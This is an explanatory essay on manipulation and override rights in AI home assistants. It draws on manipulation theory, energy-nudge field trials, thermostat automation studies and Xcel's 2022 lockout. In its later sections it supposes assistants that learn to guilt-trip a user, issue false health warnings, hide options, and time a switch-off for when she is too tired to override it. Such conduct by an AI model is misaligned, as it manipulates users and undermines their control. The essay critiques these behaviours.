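Noggle takes the ideal setting to be whatever the influencer believes it is. He models this on lying, since a person who says something false but believes it isn't lying. The same technique can therefore be manipulation or honest counsel, depending on whether the speaker means to move the listener away from that ideal or toward it. For example, someone who describes starving children vividly, so that the listener feels as sad as the speaker thinks the situation deserves, isn't manipulating the listener.

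Gillian Brock offered Noggle the counterexample of an advertiser who uses non-rational persuasion but is entirely sincere. Noggle replies that this advertiser doesn't manipulate, just as an eccentric who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat doesn't lie, although the advertising may be wrong for other reasons. His position is consistent but uncomfortable when applied to a household. If Jonas sincerely thinks that Maria ought to feel ashamed of staying up, then by Noggle's standard an assistant that shames her on his behalf isn't manipulating her, however overbearing it is.

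Nagging and emotional blackmail pose a different problem for the theory. Someone who gives in to the tenth reminder needn't have a false belief or a misplaced emotion, since she may just want the reminders to stop. Noggle answers in *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020) that manipulative pressure works only if the target acts against her own better judgment. On this account, pressure and trickery are both attempts to get someone to make a mistake. Noggle develops this idea at book length in *Manipulation* (2025).

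That fits a person who knows she should hold out but gives in. It fits Maria less well if the reminders come every three minutes, because going to bed to escape them might be sensible. At that rate the reminders may be a penalty for staying up, which would make them a mild form of coercion, or they may just be pushy. Noggle allows that a counsellor can, without manipulating someone, fail to respect her right to reject advice, and an assistant that keeps repeating advice she has rejected does the same.

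### Not caring about reasons

Klenk's own theory defines manipulation by how the influencer chose the method. On this theory, someone manipulates another person if he uses a method to get her to do, think or feel something without caring whether the method reveals any reasons she may have to do so. A manipulator would have used the same method even if it had revealed no reasons.

Caring about a person doesn't rule out manipulating them. Klenk's examples include parents and well-meaning policy designers, who may care a great deal about whether there are good reasons for what they want, but choose whatever method is most likely to bring it about. Jonas might likewise have Maria's health at heart and still tell the assistant to use any message that gets her off the sofa.

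Klenk applies the test to push notifications from the meditation app Headspace. The notifications aren't manipulative if the designers use them to show people that they have reason to meditate, but they are if the designers would have sent them anyway to keep people using the app.

An obvious objection to Klenk's definition is that it counts far too much as manipulation. Parents distract toddlers, shops play music, and people dress up for job interviews, mostly without thinking about revealing anybody's reasons. Klenk concedes that very many economic interactions would qualify, but he replies that "manipulation" shouldn't be a term of criticism and that whether a particular manipulation is wrong is a separate question. On this view, proving that an assistant manipulates Maria doesn't by itself show that anybody should stop it.

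### Five versions of one bedtime message

Suppose the assistant tries to get Maria to bed in one of five ways:

1. A plain fact: "It's 11:40, and your alarm is set for 5:45."
2. A comparison: "Most of your neighbours have already gone to bed."
3. The same plain fact, held back until the sensors detect that she is nodding off.
4. A false health warning: "Going to bed after midnight doubles your risk of a stroke."
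5. A display of disappointment: the speaker sighs and says, "I really thought you'd manage it tonight."

The theories give these answers when asked whether each message is manipulative:

| Message | Hidden influence | Leading into a mistake | Carelessness about reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fact | No | No | Only if the sender would have used anything that worked |
| Comparison with neighbours | Yes, if she can't tell what it is for | Yes, if the sender thinks the neighbours are irrelevant | Yes, if the sender chose it only because it works |
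| Timed for tiredness | Yes, unless she knows about the timing | Probably not | Depends on why the sender chose that moment |
| False health warning | Yes | Yes, if the sender knows it is false | Yes |
| Display of disappointment | No, if she sees what it is for | Yes, unless the sender thinks guilt is appropriate | Almost certainly |

The theories mostly agree that stating a plain fact is acceptable and lying is not. They disagree about the messages in between, which a company is most likely to use because they influence people without being false.

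Whether the comparison with neighbours is advice or manipulation depends on its relevance to the decision. If Maria wants to know whether her electricity use is unusually high, other people's use is relevant. She can learn almost nothing about how much sleep she needs from her neighbours' bedtimes, especially if none of them starts work at seven. A designer who knows this and includes the comparison anyway, because people dislike being the odd one out, is using what Noggle would call a red herring. The statement is true, but it draws her attention to something irrelevant to her decision.

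In the case of the timed message, Maria doesn't know that the assistant was waiting for her eyelids to droop, so the influence is hidden. But her tiredness is a good reason to go to bed, and a message that arrives when she is tired may help her notice it, so Noggle's theory seems to give the better answer here. It would be different if the assistant used the same moment to ask her to accept stricter rules or share her sleep data with an insurer, because being sleepy is no reason to agree to either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a relevant suggestion by Michael Cholbi, that people whose resistance has worn down may form intentions that don't reflect their considered values.

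The sigh is the electronic equivalent of Hansel's sulk. Maria already knows the time and knows about her shift, so the sigh gives her no new information. It makes her feel that she has let somebody down, though the manufacturer presumably has no reason to think she has. She might reasonably tell Jonas that she has disappointed nobody by watching television. If he is disappointed, he can say so himself, and she can answer him.

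Even the false warning is hard to judge, because language models sometimes produce false statements that nobody intended. If the model made up the stroke statistic and the company never noticed, the company did not manipulate anyone under Noggle's theory, because it wasn't trying to mislead them. It is harder to excuse under Klenk's theory, because a company that sends health warnings to people's homes without checking whether they are true hardly cares whether they reveal real reasons.

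All this assumes that there is someone whose intentions count. As with paternalism, that can be whoever set the assistant's goal. Klenk suspected that most AI systems couldn't aim to reveal reasons, because they didn't understand causality. That argument is much weaker now that a model can explain quite well why a nurse with an early shift might want to go to bed. But it is still unclear whether the system chose its message because it gives the nurse that reason or because such messages tend to work.

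### What monitoring adds

An assistant that has monitored Maria for six months can influence her much more than a poster that gives everyone the same message about healthy sleep, because it has recorded which evenings she stays up and what got her to bed last time. The legal scholar Karen Yeung coined the word "hypernudge" for this kind of influence. Unlike an ordinary nudge, a hypernudge is tailored to one person, changes continuously as new data come in, and is hard to notice.

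This could go wrong without anyone meaning harm. Suppose the assistant rotates through several messages for a month and records how soon Maria goes to bed after each. The plain fact works on three nights out of ten and the sigh on six. If the system's only instruction is to get her to bed earlier, it will end up using the sigh. Nobody at the company decided to make her feel guilty, and they may not even know that it happens.

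The theories lead to very different conclusions about this case. Maria hears the sigh, so the message is open, but she does not know that it beat several others in a test on her. Noggle's theory requires someone who intended to lead her astray, and there may be no such person. The case easily counts as manipulation under Klenk's theory, because a system that selects purely by results would use any message that got results. Even the plain fact would count as manipulation if it had won the test. That sounds odd, but it rightly focuses on the rule for choosing messages, since the words used on a given night could be harmless by luck.

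As a remedy, the designer could first restrict the assistant to messages that are true and relevant to Maria's own goals, and only then let it learn which of them she finds most useful. The assistant could not learn to sigh at her, but it might learn that she likes to hear how many hours she would sleep, or that she prefers to hear it before an episode starts.

Manipulation may be easier to detect in an assistant than in a person. Noggle thinks it is usually very hard to tell whether a stranger is acting manipulatively, because that depends on what the stranger believes and intends, so he puts more hope in people's consciences than in blame and punishment. An investigator could, however, read the instruction an assistant was given, the list of messages it may use and the results it was rewarded for. These records could make a legal ban on manipulation easier to enforce, provided the company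 has to hand them over.

Any message from the assistant will influence Maria somehow, but that doesn't justify choosing the one that exploits her worst moment. Some people defend nudges on the grounds that the assistant has to speak at some moment and in some tone, so it may as well choose the ones that work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers this argument with the example of a crowded subway car. Passengers can't help bumping into one another, but this doesn't entitle Jones to bump a rival for the same job out of the door just before it closes.

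An assistant can also steer Maria by leaving things out. Kühler (2021), in *Exploring the phenomenon and ethical issues of AI paternalism in health apps*, imagines an app that suggests meals and, without saying so, excludes foods it calculates are bad for the user. The user agreed to use the app, but he doubts that this amounts to agreeing to every exclusion, especially those she doesn't know about. He compares the app to a friend who, when you ask for advice, hides good options because he thinks they will do you no good. A bedtime assistant might do this by asking whether Maria would like to read or have a bath before bed, without mentioning that she could finish the episode. Each such question is trivial, but whether they add up to something serious over several months is a separate question.

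### The Beijing dormitory trial

Personalisation can replace general advice with advice the person can use, without exploiting anybody. *LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much difference this makes. It reports a field trial in student dormitories at Tsinghua University in Beijing, which tested whether weekly messages from a language model would get students to use less electricity and hot water.

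They enrolled 233 students, at most one from each room. After a four-week baseline period, a chatbot on the messaging app WeChat sent every student a weekly report for five weeks, ending in January 2025. The report covered the student's own consumption and compared it with that of similar students. The researchers assigned students at random to three groups:

- The text group (77 students) opened the report through a link.
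- The image group (78) saw the same report as a picture in the chat.
- The personalised group (78) got the picture, plus a suggestion of what to do, a scene from daily life in which to do it, and a rough everyday equivalent of the savings.

The model received each student's profile, including answers to a psychological survey, along with recent consumption, earlier suggestions and any comments the student had sent. It also drew on a library of tips from 3,219 public documents. Its instructions limited it to low-risk suggestions. A researcher checked every suggestion against safety criteria before it went out, found none that raised concerns, and edited none.

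The personalised group used 0.56 kWh less electricity per room per day than the text group (p = 0.014), or about 2.0 kWh against 2.6. The personalised group used 32.4% less than in the baseline period, and the text group 14.1% less. The image group did only slightly better than the text group, so the picture doesn't explain the result. Most of the personalised group's advantage had appeared by the second week, and it lasted until the end of the trial.

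The result for hot water was less convincing. The personalised group used 31.1 litres per person per day and the text group 34.7, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.087). The image group used only a litre more than the personalised group.

Several things weaken the evidence. Li and colleagues excluded students if more than 40% of their daily entries were missing or invalid, which left 169 for the electricity analysis and 166 for hot water. Each analysis therefore lost more than a quarter of the students, although the share lost was similar in all the groups and the electricity finding held in a check for selective dropout. The students were paid volunteers at one university in one winter, and they looked up their own readings and reported them to the chatbot. A follow-up survey three months later found little sign of relapse, but it relied on self-reports. The messages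 cost about $8 per student and saved about $2 in utility bills, though running a model has become much cheaper since.

The personalised messages mostly don't look like manipulation. They contained far more language about planning than the ordinary reports did (19.2% of their content, against 0.4%) and more about particular appliances. A student who reads that she could switch something off before leaving for class can check whether the advice makes sense and ignore it if it doesn't. The model also selected suggestions for feasibility, relevance and expected savings, rather than choosing whichever wording got the most obedience. The researchers estimated that the messages worked best on students who already cared more about conservation, as you would expect if the messages were helping people do what they already wanted.

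The trial can't settle the matter because it tested the whole package at once, without separating the effect of useful advice from that of novelty or vividness. An earlier survey experiment by the same group, *Potential of large language model-powered nudges* (Li, Tong and colleagues, 2025), gives slightly more cause for concern. It showed students sample messages and asked about their intentions to conserve. On a five-point scale, intentions averaged 3.63 with no message, 3.79 with usage figures and 3.93 with both usage figures and a model's suggestions. Yet the students who saw the suggestions ranked them as the least important part of the message. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the suggestions may have worked without people's conscious awareness.

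If that is right, even a sensible tip can be a partly hidden influence, but the inference is shaky because people can find their own usage figures more important than a tip and still be aware that the tip gave them an idea. Intentions are also a poor guide to behaviour. Li and colleagues cite a trial of chatbot conversations with parents about HPV vaccination, in which the increase in parents' intention to vaccinate had disappeared by a 45-day follow-up and no group reported higher uptake.

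Li and colleagues suggest that hot water was harder to save because it involves comfort and habit, whereas turning off an unused light requires no sacrifice. Changing a bedtime is probably more like saving hot water, since Maria would be giving up the best hour of her day. Honest advice may therefore have less effect on her bedtime than it had on the students' electricity use, and a designer will then be tempted to try the sigh.

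The trial measured electricity by the room but messaged only one person in each room, so anyone else who lived there could have ended up with a darker or colder room without ever receiving a suggestion.

### Rules for designers

Principles for persuasive technology have existed since at least 1999, when a list of eight appeared. Under that list, designers should not have motives or seek outcomes that would be unethical if a person did the persuading without technology. They should take responsibility for effects they could reasonably have predicted. They should respect users' privacy as much as their own and examine especially closely any design that passes personal information to a third party. They should disclose their motives, methods and intended outcomes, and should not misinform. They should never try to persuade anyone of something they wouldn't consent to be persuaded of themselves.

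Most of the bad bedtime messages fail at least one of these. The false stroke warning is misinformation, even if the company means well. The list's example is a bathroom scale that shows a teenage girl a weight below her real one, to protect her from an eating disorder. Once she steps on another scale, she may stop trusting any such device.

The disclosure rule is weaker than it looks because it allows an exception when disclosure would significantly undermine an otherwise ethical goal. Hidden influence tends to stop working once people know about it, so a designer who wants to dim Maria's lights imperceptibly could claim the exception every time. It would be better to drop the exception for anything aimed at a competent adult in her own home. The last principle also has a gap. Jonas likes early nights and might happily consent to a speaker that sighs at him, but that doesn't show whether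 Maria would.

*Technology for Behavior Change* (Diefenbach, Kapsner and colleagues, 2016) discusses a design that doesn't rely on secrecy. Keymoment is a key rack that holds a car key and a bicycle key. When someone takes the car key, the rack drops the bicycle key at their feet. They can then pick it up and cycle, or hang it back and drive. Someone who is tired of this can put the bicycle key on top of the rack, where it won't fall, or swap the two keys so that the rack promotes driving. The rack is mildly annoying, but its purpose is obvious. The discussion gives no figures on whether it gets people cycling, and the participants admit that the long-term effects of such designs need more study.

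An assistant could do something similar for Maria by asking after each episode whether she wants to watch another or go to bed, and accepting her answer. She should be able to turn the question off without going through Jonas. The computer scientist Daniel Ullrich, a participant in the discussion, says he would prefer a rather strong influence when choosing for himself and a rather weak one when choosing for someone else. That would be a good default for a home where one person's account sets the rules. Maria could ask for a reminder every ten minutes after eleven, but Jonas shouldn't be able to set that up for her.

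## Acting on appliances while the user can override

Maria can ignore the speaker's reminder about her early shift and keep watching her episode. But if the assistant switches the television off, she has to find the remote, press a button and wait for the programme to load before she can continue. A default action therefore puts the effort on the person who wants things to stay as they were.

The effort of overriding an appliance matters morally even when it is tiny, because people often don't make tiny efforts, so whoever chooses the default largely chooses what happens. Acting first also makes it harder for the assistant to tell what a person wants. If Maria goes to bed after a reminder, she has probably decided to, but if she goes after the assistant turns off her screen, she may have agreed with it or been too tired to override it, and the sensor data will look the same. Overriding is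 also harder for some people than for others. A guest may not know which app controls the heating, and someone who is asleep can't override anything.

### The Canadian utility experiment

Electricity companies have tested default actions in thousands of homes, because they want households to use less power when demand peaks. Bailey, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Take the Load Off*, measured how much it matters who has to act. They ran an experiment with a large Canadian utility and about 1,000 households for 17 months, ending in June 2023. Of these, 365 households served only as a comparison. The other 603 received notice of about three "peak events" a month, each lasting three hours in the morning or evening. A household normally earned $1 for cutting its use by 10% during an event and up to $3 for cutting it by half. These households were in three programmes:

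- **By hand (242 households):** people had to go round the house turning things off.
- **App control (184):** the utility fitted controllers to water heaters, electric heating or car chargers, so that people could turn them off from a phone.
- **Automatic (177):** people had the same controllers, but the utility turned down the heating, delayed the charging or switched off the water heater. They could cancel this in the app before an event, or for a single device while it was going on.

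Each household had its own random schedule of events, so the researchers could compare homes with and without an event at the same hour. During events, electricity use fell by 26.3% in the automatic programme, 4.8% with app control and 5.3% with manual control. People in the automatic programme opted out in only 4% of cases, counting each controlled device in each event as a separate case.

The comparison between the automatic and app-control groups is the most useful, because both had the same equipment and were offered the same rewards. Most people in the app-control group didn't press the button to start saving, and most in the automatic group didn't press the button to stop it. Doubling the top reward to $6 on some evenings made no detectable difference. On event days when nobody in the house opened the app, use still fell by about 22% in the automatic homes, compared with 2% in the app-control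 homes.

The households had all volunteered, which limits what the result can show. The utility advertised its app widely, including by email to about 306,000 residential customers, and roughly 9,000 households joined. Of these, 1,661 were eligible, all homeowners and none living in flats. The researchers randomly chose which programme to offer each one. Of those offered the automatic programme, 42% ended up in it, compared with 48% for app control and 59% for the manual programme. Failed installations explain some of the gap.

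The people in the automatic group had joined an app and then agreed to let the utility run some of their appliances. The 26.3% is therefore the effect of a default action on people who had chosen it, and a utility that imposed the same programme on everyone might get a very different response. When Bailey and colleagues included households that hadn't joined, the estimated savings shrank, as expected, but the automatic programme stayed well ahead.

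They conclude from the similar take-up of the two programmes with controllers that automatic management is "not as unpalatable as one might expect". That seems fair for the homeowners who signed up, but more than half of those invited never took part, and one person's agreement enrolled everyone in the house. A lodger who woke to a cold room at seven may have had no say. Whether the homeowner's consent covers the utility's goals as well as the rewards is a separate question.

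### Thermostats that respond to electricity prices

In the Canadian trial, the utility warned people before every event. A default action can also run every day without a warning each time. Blonz, Palmer and colleagues (2025) studied one such feature, made by the thermostat company Ecobee, in *Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Prices*. In Ontario, electricity costs most between 11 am and 5 pm on summer weekdays. Ecobee's feature raises the target temperature by 1 to 4°F during those hours, so the air conditioner runs less.

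The study covered 2,133 households that already had an Ecobee thermostat. In August 2019, the company encouraged 1,319 of them, chosen at random, to turn on a package that included the feature. To turn it on, households had to accept the terms and then enter their electricity supplier and price plan. Many people stopped partway, and the feature became active in only 367 of those 1,319 homes.

In homes that activated the feature, the air conditioner's compressor ran 7.3 fewer minutes in each peak hour, an 88% cut from the control homes' average of 8.25 minutes. Across all the encouraged households, including those that never activated it, the cut was only 1.7 minutes an hour.

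The researchers measured discomfort as the gap between the actual temperature and the one the household usually chose, counting it only when a motion sensor detected someone at home. On average, the feature widened this gap by 0.20 to 0.25°F during peak hours, which hardly anyone would notice. But in the third of households where people were most often at home by day, the gap grew by 0.4 to 1.0°F. The other two-thirds had no significant increase. All three groups cut their air conditioning by about the same amount, saving roughly C$0.22 to C$0.29 a day.

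Blonz and colleagues call this a "win-win" for the two-thirds, and they are right that cooling an empty house is wasteful. The remaining third presumably includes many retired people and parents of small children, who gave up some comfort for the same 25 cents. The person who felt the heat may not have been the one who accepted the terms.

People overrode their thermostats by turning them down during peak hours on about 5% of summer days. When they did, they cancelled almost all of the feature's effect on the target temperature. The 5% includes homes without the feature, where people were overriding their own schedules. It leaves out days when someone had already put the thermostat on hold by 10 am. Before the trial, the thermostats were on hold for about a third of daytime hours, so the 5% understates how often people took control.

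Customers could also set the feature's intensity from 1 (off) to 5, and Ecobee preset it to 4. Over nearly six months, the average setting stayed just below 4, and 72% of households never changed their first choice. Of those that did, 55% turned it down and 45% turned it up. About 7% switched the feature off after starting with it on.

These customers had agreed to share anonymised data with researchers but didn't know they were part of an experiment. Blonz and colleagues count this as a strength, since people who don't know about a study can't change their behaviour because of it. No ethics board approved the research, because the organisation that employed the researchers when it began didn't have one. The risk was small, and Ecobee randomised only the encouragement, so each household still had to turn the feature on. An assistant that randomly chose the nights on which it switched off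 Maria's television would be much harder to defend, even if she had ticked a box about sharing data.

### When overrides cancel the savings

Other researchers have found that people override smart thermostats often enough to cancel the energy savings. Brandon, Clapp and colleagues analysed two field experiments in which some California households received a free smart thermostat, in *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies* (2022). Engineering models had predicted substantial savings, but on the assumption that people would leave the thermostat alone. An earlier draft, *Smart Tech, Dumb Humans* (2021), reports no significant effect on energy use among nearly 1,400 volunteers, and rules out savings above 4.3% for electricity and 2.9% for gas. People programmed sensible schedules, then frequently overrode them with settings that used more energy.

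These households were overriding schedules they had set themselves, so the result isn't evidence that people resent outside control. They may be more like Maria, who makes a sensible plan on Sunday and drops it on Thursday.

Utility programmes also lose savings to overrides, although estimates vary. *Who Programs Their Thermostat and How?* (Méndez, Meier and colleagues, 2026) cites research from 2019 and 2021 for the claim that such programmes lose nearly half of their potential reductions to overrides. *Beyond Automation* (Bourg, Godinez and colleagues, 2026), a field test, cites a much lower loss of 14.8% for California in 2019.

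Bourg and colleagues ran their own test in 63 California homes with two brands of thermostat. In May 2025 they tried changing the target temperature every hour to follow the price of electricity, which meant notifying people up to seven times in one session. No thermostat completed every instruction on any test day. Bourg and colleagues blame the constant notifications, which is plausible, but their data also suggest another explanation. The brand involved rejected an instruction only when the thermostat wasn't in cooling mode, and many people may have had their cooling off in the mild May weather.

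On summer days, slightly more people opted out when the system had cooled the house beforehand, a step utilities often recommend for comfort. In interviews, participants said they were more sensitive to the temperature after this extra cooling. People who opted out tended to set the thermostat about a degree beyond its setting before the event. An unwelcome default action can therefore leave a household using more energy than if the system had done nothing.

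Reported override rates differ partly because researchers count different things. *Motivations and Actions of Human-Building Interactions from Environmental Momentary Assessments* (2025) cites a 2017 figure that up to 30% of households override during events, whereas the 4% in Canada is a share of occasions.

| Source | What it counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Bailey and colleagues | Devices opted out, per event | 4% |
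| Blonz and colleagues | Summer days with an override in peak hours | About 5% |
| Blonz and colleagues | Households that overrode at least once | 77% |
| Bourg and colleagues, citing earlier research | Opt-outs over California's 2019 season | 14.8% |
| *Motivations and Actions*, citing earlier research | Households that override during events | Up to 30% |

Most households may override at some point even if the rate per event is low. If each household opted out of 4% of events at random, 87% of households would opt out at least once over 50 events (1 − 0.96⁵⁰ ≈ 0.87). Bourg and colleagues add that utilities remove customers who opt out often, which lowers the reported rates. A company can truthfully advertise that customers accept 96% of its actions even if most customers have objected to at least one.

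### Acceptance or inertia

People who rarely override a default action may accept it, or they may not notice it, not know how to stop it or not bother to.

The Ecobee data give some evidence that people accepted the automated changes. Since 77% of households overrode their thermostats at some point, most people evidently knew how. They also did it more often on hot days, when it mattered more, overriding on over 6% of days above 80°F compared with only 2.8% of days that stayed below 70°F. The gap between the actual and preferred temperature rose quickly just before an override. Blonz and colleagues conclude that their results reflect more than a bias towards defaults, which seems right for people who were at home and felt warm.

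The Canadian trial, however, suggests that leaving an automatic system alone doesn't show that people want to save electricity. If it did, the app-control group's failure to press the button would show that its members didn't want to. But the researchers had randomly drawn both groups from the same pool of customers, and similar shares of each had accepted, so it is unlikely that most of one group wanted the savings and most of the other didn't. It seems more likely that people in both groups cared too little to press a button either way.

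Méndez and colleagues found a similar pattern in nine years of data from 1,263 Ecobee households in California. In 63.4% of them, people used only the factory schedules, which differed little in temperature. Their settings did not detectably change in response to the pandemic in 2020, although many people were now at home all day. Some may have been comfortable, but it would be surprising if the old settings suited almost all of them as well in 2020 as before.

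If people don't override a three-hour delay to their water heater because they don't care much, their indifference is enough to justify it, since the household loses almost nothing and the grid benefits. Their silence would justify much less if the action took away something they valued. Maria would at least notice her television going off, so leaving it off would be better evidence of agreement than a thermostat owner's silence. But the assistant acts late at night, when she has the least energy to object.

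A company that wanted to know which explanation was right could collect better data:

1. It could ask some people for a yes or no before each action, with nothing preselected, and compare the share who say yes with the share who don't override. If 96% don't override but only 60% say yes, much of the apparent acceptance is inertia.
2. It could randomly vary the effort, so that some people can override with one press and others need several steps. If people accept the action, this should make little difference.
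3. It could ask the people affected, soon afterwards, whether they had noticed the action and knew how to stop it. This has to include those without the app.

The second test has its own ethical problem, because it makes life harder for some customers in order to learn about them. A better test would keep the existing override for half the customers and make it easier to use for the other half.

### Whether some default is unavoidable

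Defenders of default actions can reply that concerns about inertia support their case. A thermostat has to leave the factory with some schedule, and if most households never change it, the manufacturer's engineers are choosing the temperature in most homes. The defenders' argument is the same as for the timing of messages: the engineers can't avoid choosing, so they may as well choose a good schedule.

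This argument is strong for thermostats but weaker for a television that Maria has already turned on. The obvious default is for the television to stay on until somebody turns it off, so an assistant that switches it off at midnight is making a choice that nobody had to make. The argument shows that a device needs an initial setting, but not that the setting should change in response to what Maria does.

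That further argument is easy to make when the device adapts to what people want. In the Ecobee trial, the people who felt the discomfort were those at home, so the company could have left the temperature alone in their houses. All three groups cut their use by similar amounts, so sparing the third who were most often at home would have removed nearly all the measured discomfort and lost only about a third of the savings. An adaptive default would have caused less discomfort than a fixed one, although it would have relied on a motion sensor.

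A device that adapts in order to change a user's behaviour can learn when she is least likely to override it. Suppose two assistants have monitored Maria for months. One has learned that she usually stops watching television after two episodes, so it switches the television off after the second. The other has learned that she turns the television back on if it goes off at 11:30 but is too tired to do so at 12:10, so it waits until 12:10. Both switch the television off, and Maria can override either with one press. But the second assistant chose a time when it predicted she wouldn't, so her failure to override it can't count as evidence that she agrees.

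For this reason, an adaptive default meant to change someone's behaviour needs more justification than a fixed one. Maria should have chosen the goal herself and should know how the system chooses when to act. The designer should also be able to say that the default would be the same if overriding took no effort. The late switch-off fails this last condition, since its only advantage is that Maria is too tired to reach for the remote.

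A company can exploit inertia just as well with a fixed default, so fixed defaults need defending too. Ecobee's preset of 4 out of 5 was the same for everyone, and most people left it roughly there. But a customer can learn a fixed preset once and plan around it, and a journalist or regulator can buy the product and check it. Neither is possible when the default differs in every home and changes from week to week.

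### How often agents get it wrong

Overrides also matter because assistants make mistakes. *SMH-Bench* (2026), a test published by the appliance maker Midea and several universities, put 13 language models in charge of simulated homes with up to 135 devices. The models had to carry out 1,100 tasks, such as turning on the fans in every room above a certain humidity. They failed a task if they left a device in the wrong state or changed one they should have left alone.

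The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, completed 85.2% of the tasks when it could look up the state of the home as it went. Simple commands were easier, with a top score of 95.3%. The models did worst at setting up standing rules, such as turning off the hall light once the kitchen has been still for fifteen minutes. No model got more than 70.7% of these right.

This does not mean there is a 15% chance of a wrong action. Some failures were garbled outputs, which would probably do nothing in a real home. In others, the model asked a question when it should have acted, or acted when it should have asked. Newer models would presumably do better. The weakness with standing rules still matters, because a bedtime routine is a standing rule and an error in one can repeat every night.

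The test also doesn't cover actions that nobody asked for. Each task began with a user's request, so there was a right answer to compare with. When a monitoring assistant switches off Maria's television unasked, it can carry out the action perfectly and still be wrong about whether she wanted to go to bed. Usually only she can correct that mistake, so she needs an override that works.

### What makes an override real

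An override should work immediately, which is easy for a television but harder for appliances that act slowly. If a utility delays charging a car overnight, pressing "cancel" at seven in the morning doesn't help a driver with an empty battery. Houses also respond slowly: in the Ecobee trial, rooms took about three hours on average to become uncomfortably warm, and they cooled only gradually after an override. With appliances like these, people need a warning early enough to use the override. Bailey and colleagues' participants received notices 21 hours and 2 hours before each event, which seems about right for a car or a water tank.

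People should also be able to override the agent at the device itself. If the only override button is in Jonas's app, the television is effectively locked for Maria. The Canadian households could adjust their thermostats by hand and switch off the controllers on other devices, but they could cancel a whole event in advance only in the app. Thermostats accounted for 90% of opt-outs, perhaps because they are within reach on the wall, or because people notice a cold room sooner than a cooling water tank.

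It is harder to say when an override is free of penalty. *Motivations and Actions* notes that people who override during an event forfeit the incentive, and that some override because they value their autonomy. Losing a $3 reward doesn't seem like a penalty, because the utility was paying for a reduction it didn't get, and the household is no worse off than if it had never joined. Losing a summer's discount for overriding on one hot afternoon would be more like a penalty. At home, the penalty is more likely to be social. If every override shows up on Jonas's phone, Maria may leave the television off to avoid a conversation about it, so the record of her overrides should be private unless she chooses to share it.

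Finally, the system should remember the override. If Maria turns the television back on at midnight and the assistant switches it off again at 12:20 and 12:40, she has to turn it on three times to keep watching. On Ecobee thermostats, an override normally expires when the next scheduled temperature begins. That is sensible for someone who only wants a cooler room for an hour, but people who want to stop the automation permanently need a way to do so. Only one of the two brands in the California test has a permanent hold that blocks outside adjustments.

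An assistant can also misuse the overrides it remembers. The one that learned to wait until 12:10 used its record of all Maria's overrides to find a time when she wouldn't object. A system should treat an override as an instruction about what she wants, and designers should bar it from using the same data to get around her next time. If she has turned the television back on three nights in a row, the assistant should ask whether she still wants the rule.

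An operator may still be able to remove an override that meets all these conditions. The California brand without a permanent hold has a setting that lets operators block all overrides, which Bourg and colleagues left off. An operator that turned it on during a heatwave would remove the override when people needed it most. In 2022, a utility similarly locked some Colorado customers out of their thermostats.

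## Locking the user out of control

On 30 August 2022, with temperatures in the 90s Fahrenheit, Tony Talarico tried to turn up the air conditioning at his partner's home in Arvada, Colorado. The thermostat showed an "energy emergency" message. He could normally override such messages, but this time the setting stayed at 78 or 79°F (about 26°C). The electricity company Xcel Energy had locked the thermostats of about 22,000 customers for hours (Calma, 2022; Denver7, *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'*). Some customers wrote on social media that their homes had reached 88°F (31°C).

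According to Xcel, all of these customers had joined AC Rewards, a programme that lets the company adjust thermostats when electricity demand is high. They received $100 for joining and $25 a year after that. An evaluation in Xcel Energy's *Summary of 60-Day Notice* (2022) describes how the programme normally worked. In the summer of 2020, Xcel used it 15 times, each time raising the temperature setting by 4°F for four or six hours. Customers could cancel each adjustment by changing the temperature back.

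The lockout was the first in the programme's six years. Emmett Romine, an Xcel vice president, blamed an unexpected outage in Pueblo combined with hot weather and heavy use of air conditioning. He defended the lockout by saying that customers had chosen to join for the money and had agreed to give up some control, and that brief discomfort helped everybody.

Customers could normally opt out at any time, but in rare system emergencies Xcel Energy could make an adjustment that they couldn't override, according to Boston 25 News (2022). The contract Xcel used for the same programme in Minnesota in 2019 allowed these "Mandatory Events" only after an official alert that a supplier could no longer meet its customers' expected demand, and it required Xcel to notify customers by email. It set no maximum length or indoor temperature for the events.

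### What the customers objected to

Denver7 reported in a follow-up that Lisa Bledsoe of Greeley thought her air conditioner had broken when her house reached 80°F, and paid $99 for a repair visit. She wasn't in AC Rewards, but had joined an older Xcel programme about ten years earlier. Xcel had reason to expect this kind of confusion. Its own evaluation, finished a year before the lockout, found that only 44% of customers surveyed just after an adjustment knew that one had happened. Many new members expected an email or a message in the thermostat's app, but Xcel had stopped sending emails. Customers had also been able to override every adjustment for six summers, so they would have expected that to continue.

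Better notice would have prevented the surprise but not the loss of control. Talarico said that being unable to control the thermostat "doesn't sit right with us", even if it happened rarely. The company's best answer is that the alternative could have been worse, since a house at 79°F with working air conditioning is better off than one with no power. *Electricity Demand Response* (O'Connor, 2026) explains that when demand exceeds supply, the result can be damaged equipment and long blackouts, and that utilities sometimes cut off one area after another to prevent this.

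But the lock has to be compared with an adjustment that people can override, as well as with a blackout. In the 2020 surveys, about 20% of customers said they had opted out of an event. If every household saves the same amount, an adjustment with an override still delivers about 80% of the possible savings, and the lock adds only the rest. More people would presumably override on a very hot day, so the real gain may have been larger, and it could matter a great deal if the grid was close to failing. Xcel could also have limited the risk to customers with a lock that released once a house became too hot. The evaluation had advised the company to consider a temperature threshold.

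Other people said they had never agreed to anything. Thomas Nunley told Denver7 that he hadn't signed up or received any rewards, but Xcel took over his thermostat anyway. Xcel said everyone in its programmes had volunteered. Even if every account holder had, households in the evaluation's survey had about three people in summer, so 22,000 locked thermostats could have affected some 66,000 people, most of whom had signed nothing. The Minnesota contract required the customer to "reasonably attempt to restrict access by others" to the thermostat. That is a sensible rule against tampering, but it also makes the person who gets the $25 responsible for keeping the rest of the family away from the controls.

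### What Xcel changed

Romine agreed that customers should know what was happening and why, but said more events were possible if the heat continued. Xcel Energy's *2022 Third Quarter Colorado DSM Roundtable Update* (2022) reported over 6,300 new participants since January but didn't mention the lockout. Most of those nine months came before the lockout, so the figure is weak evidence of whether the lockout put people off.

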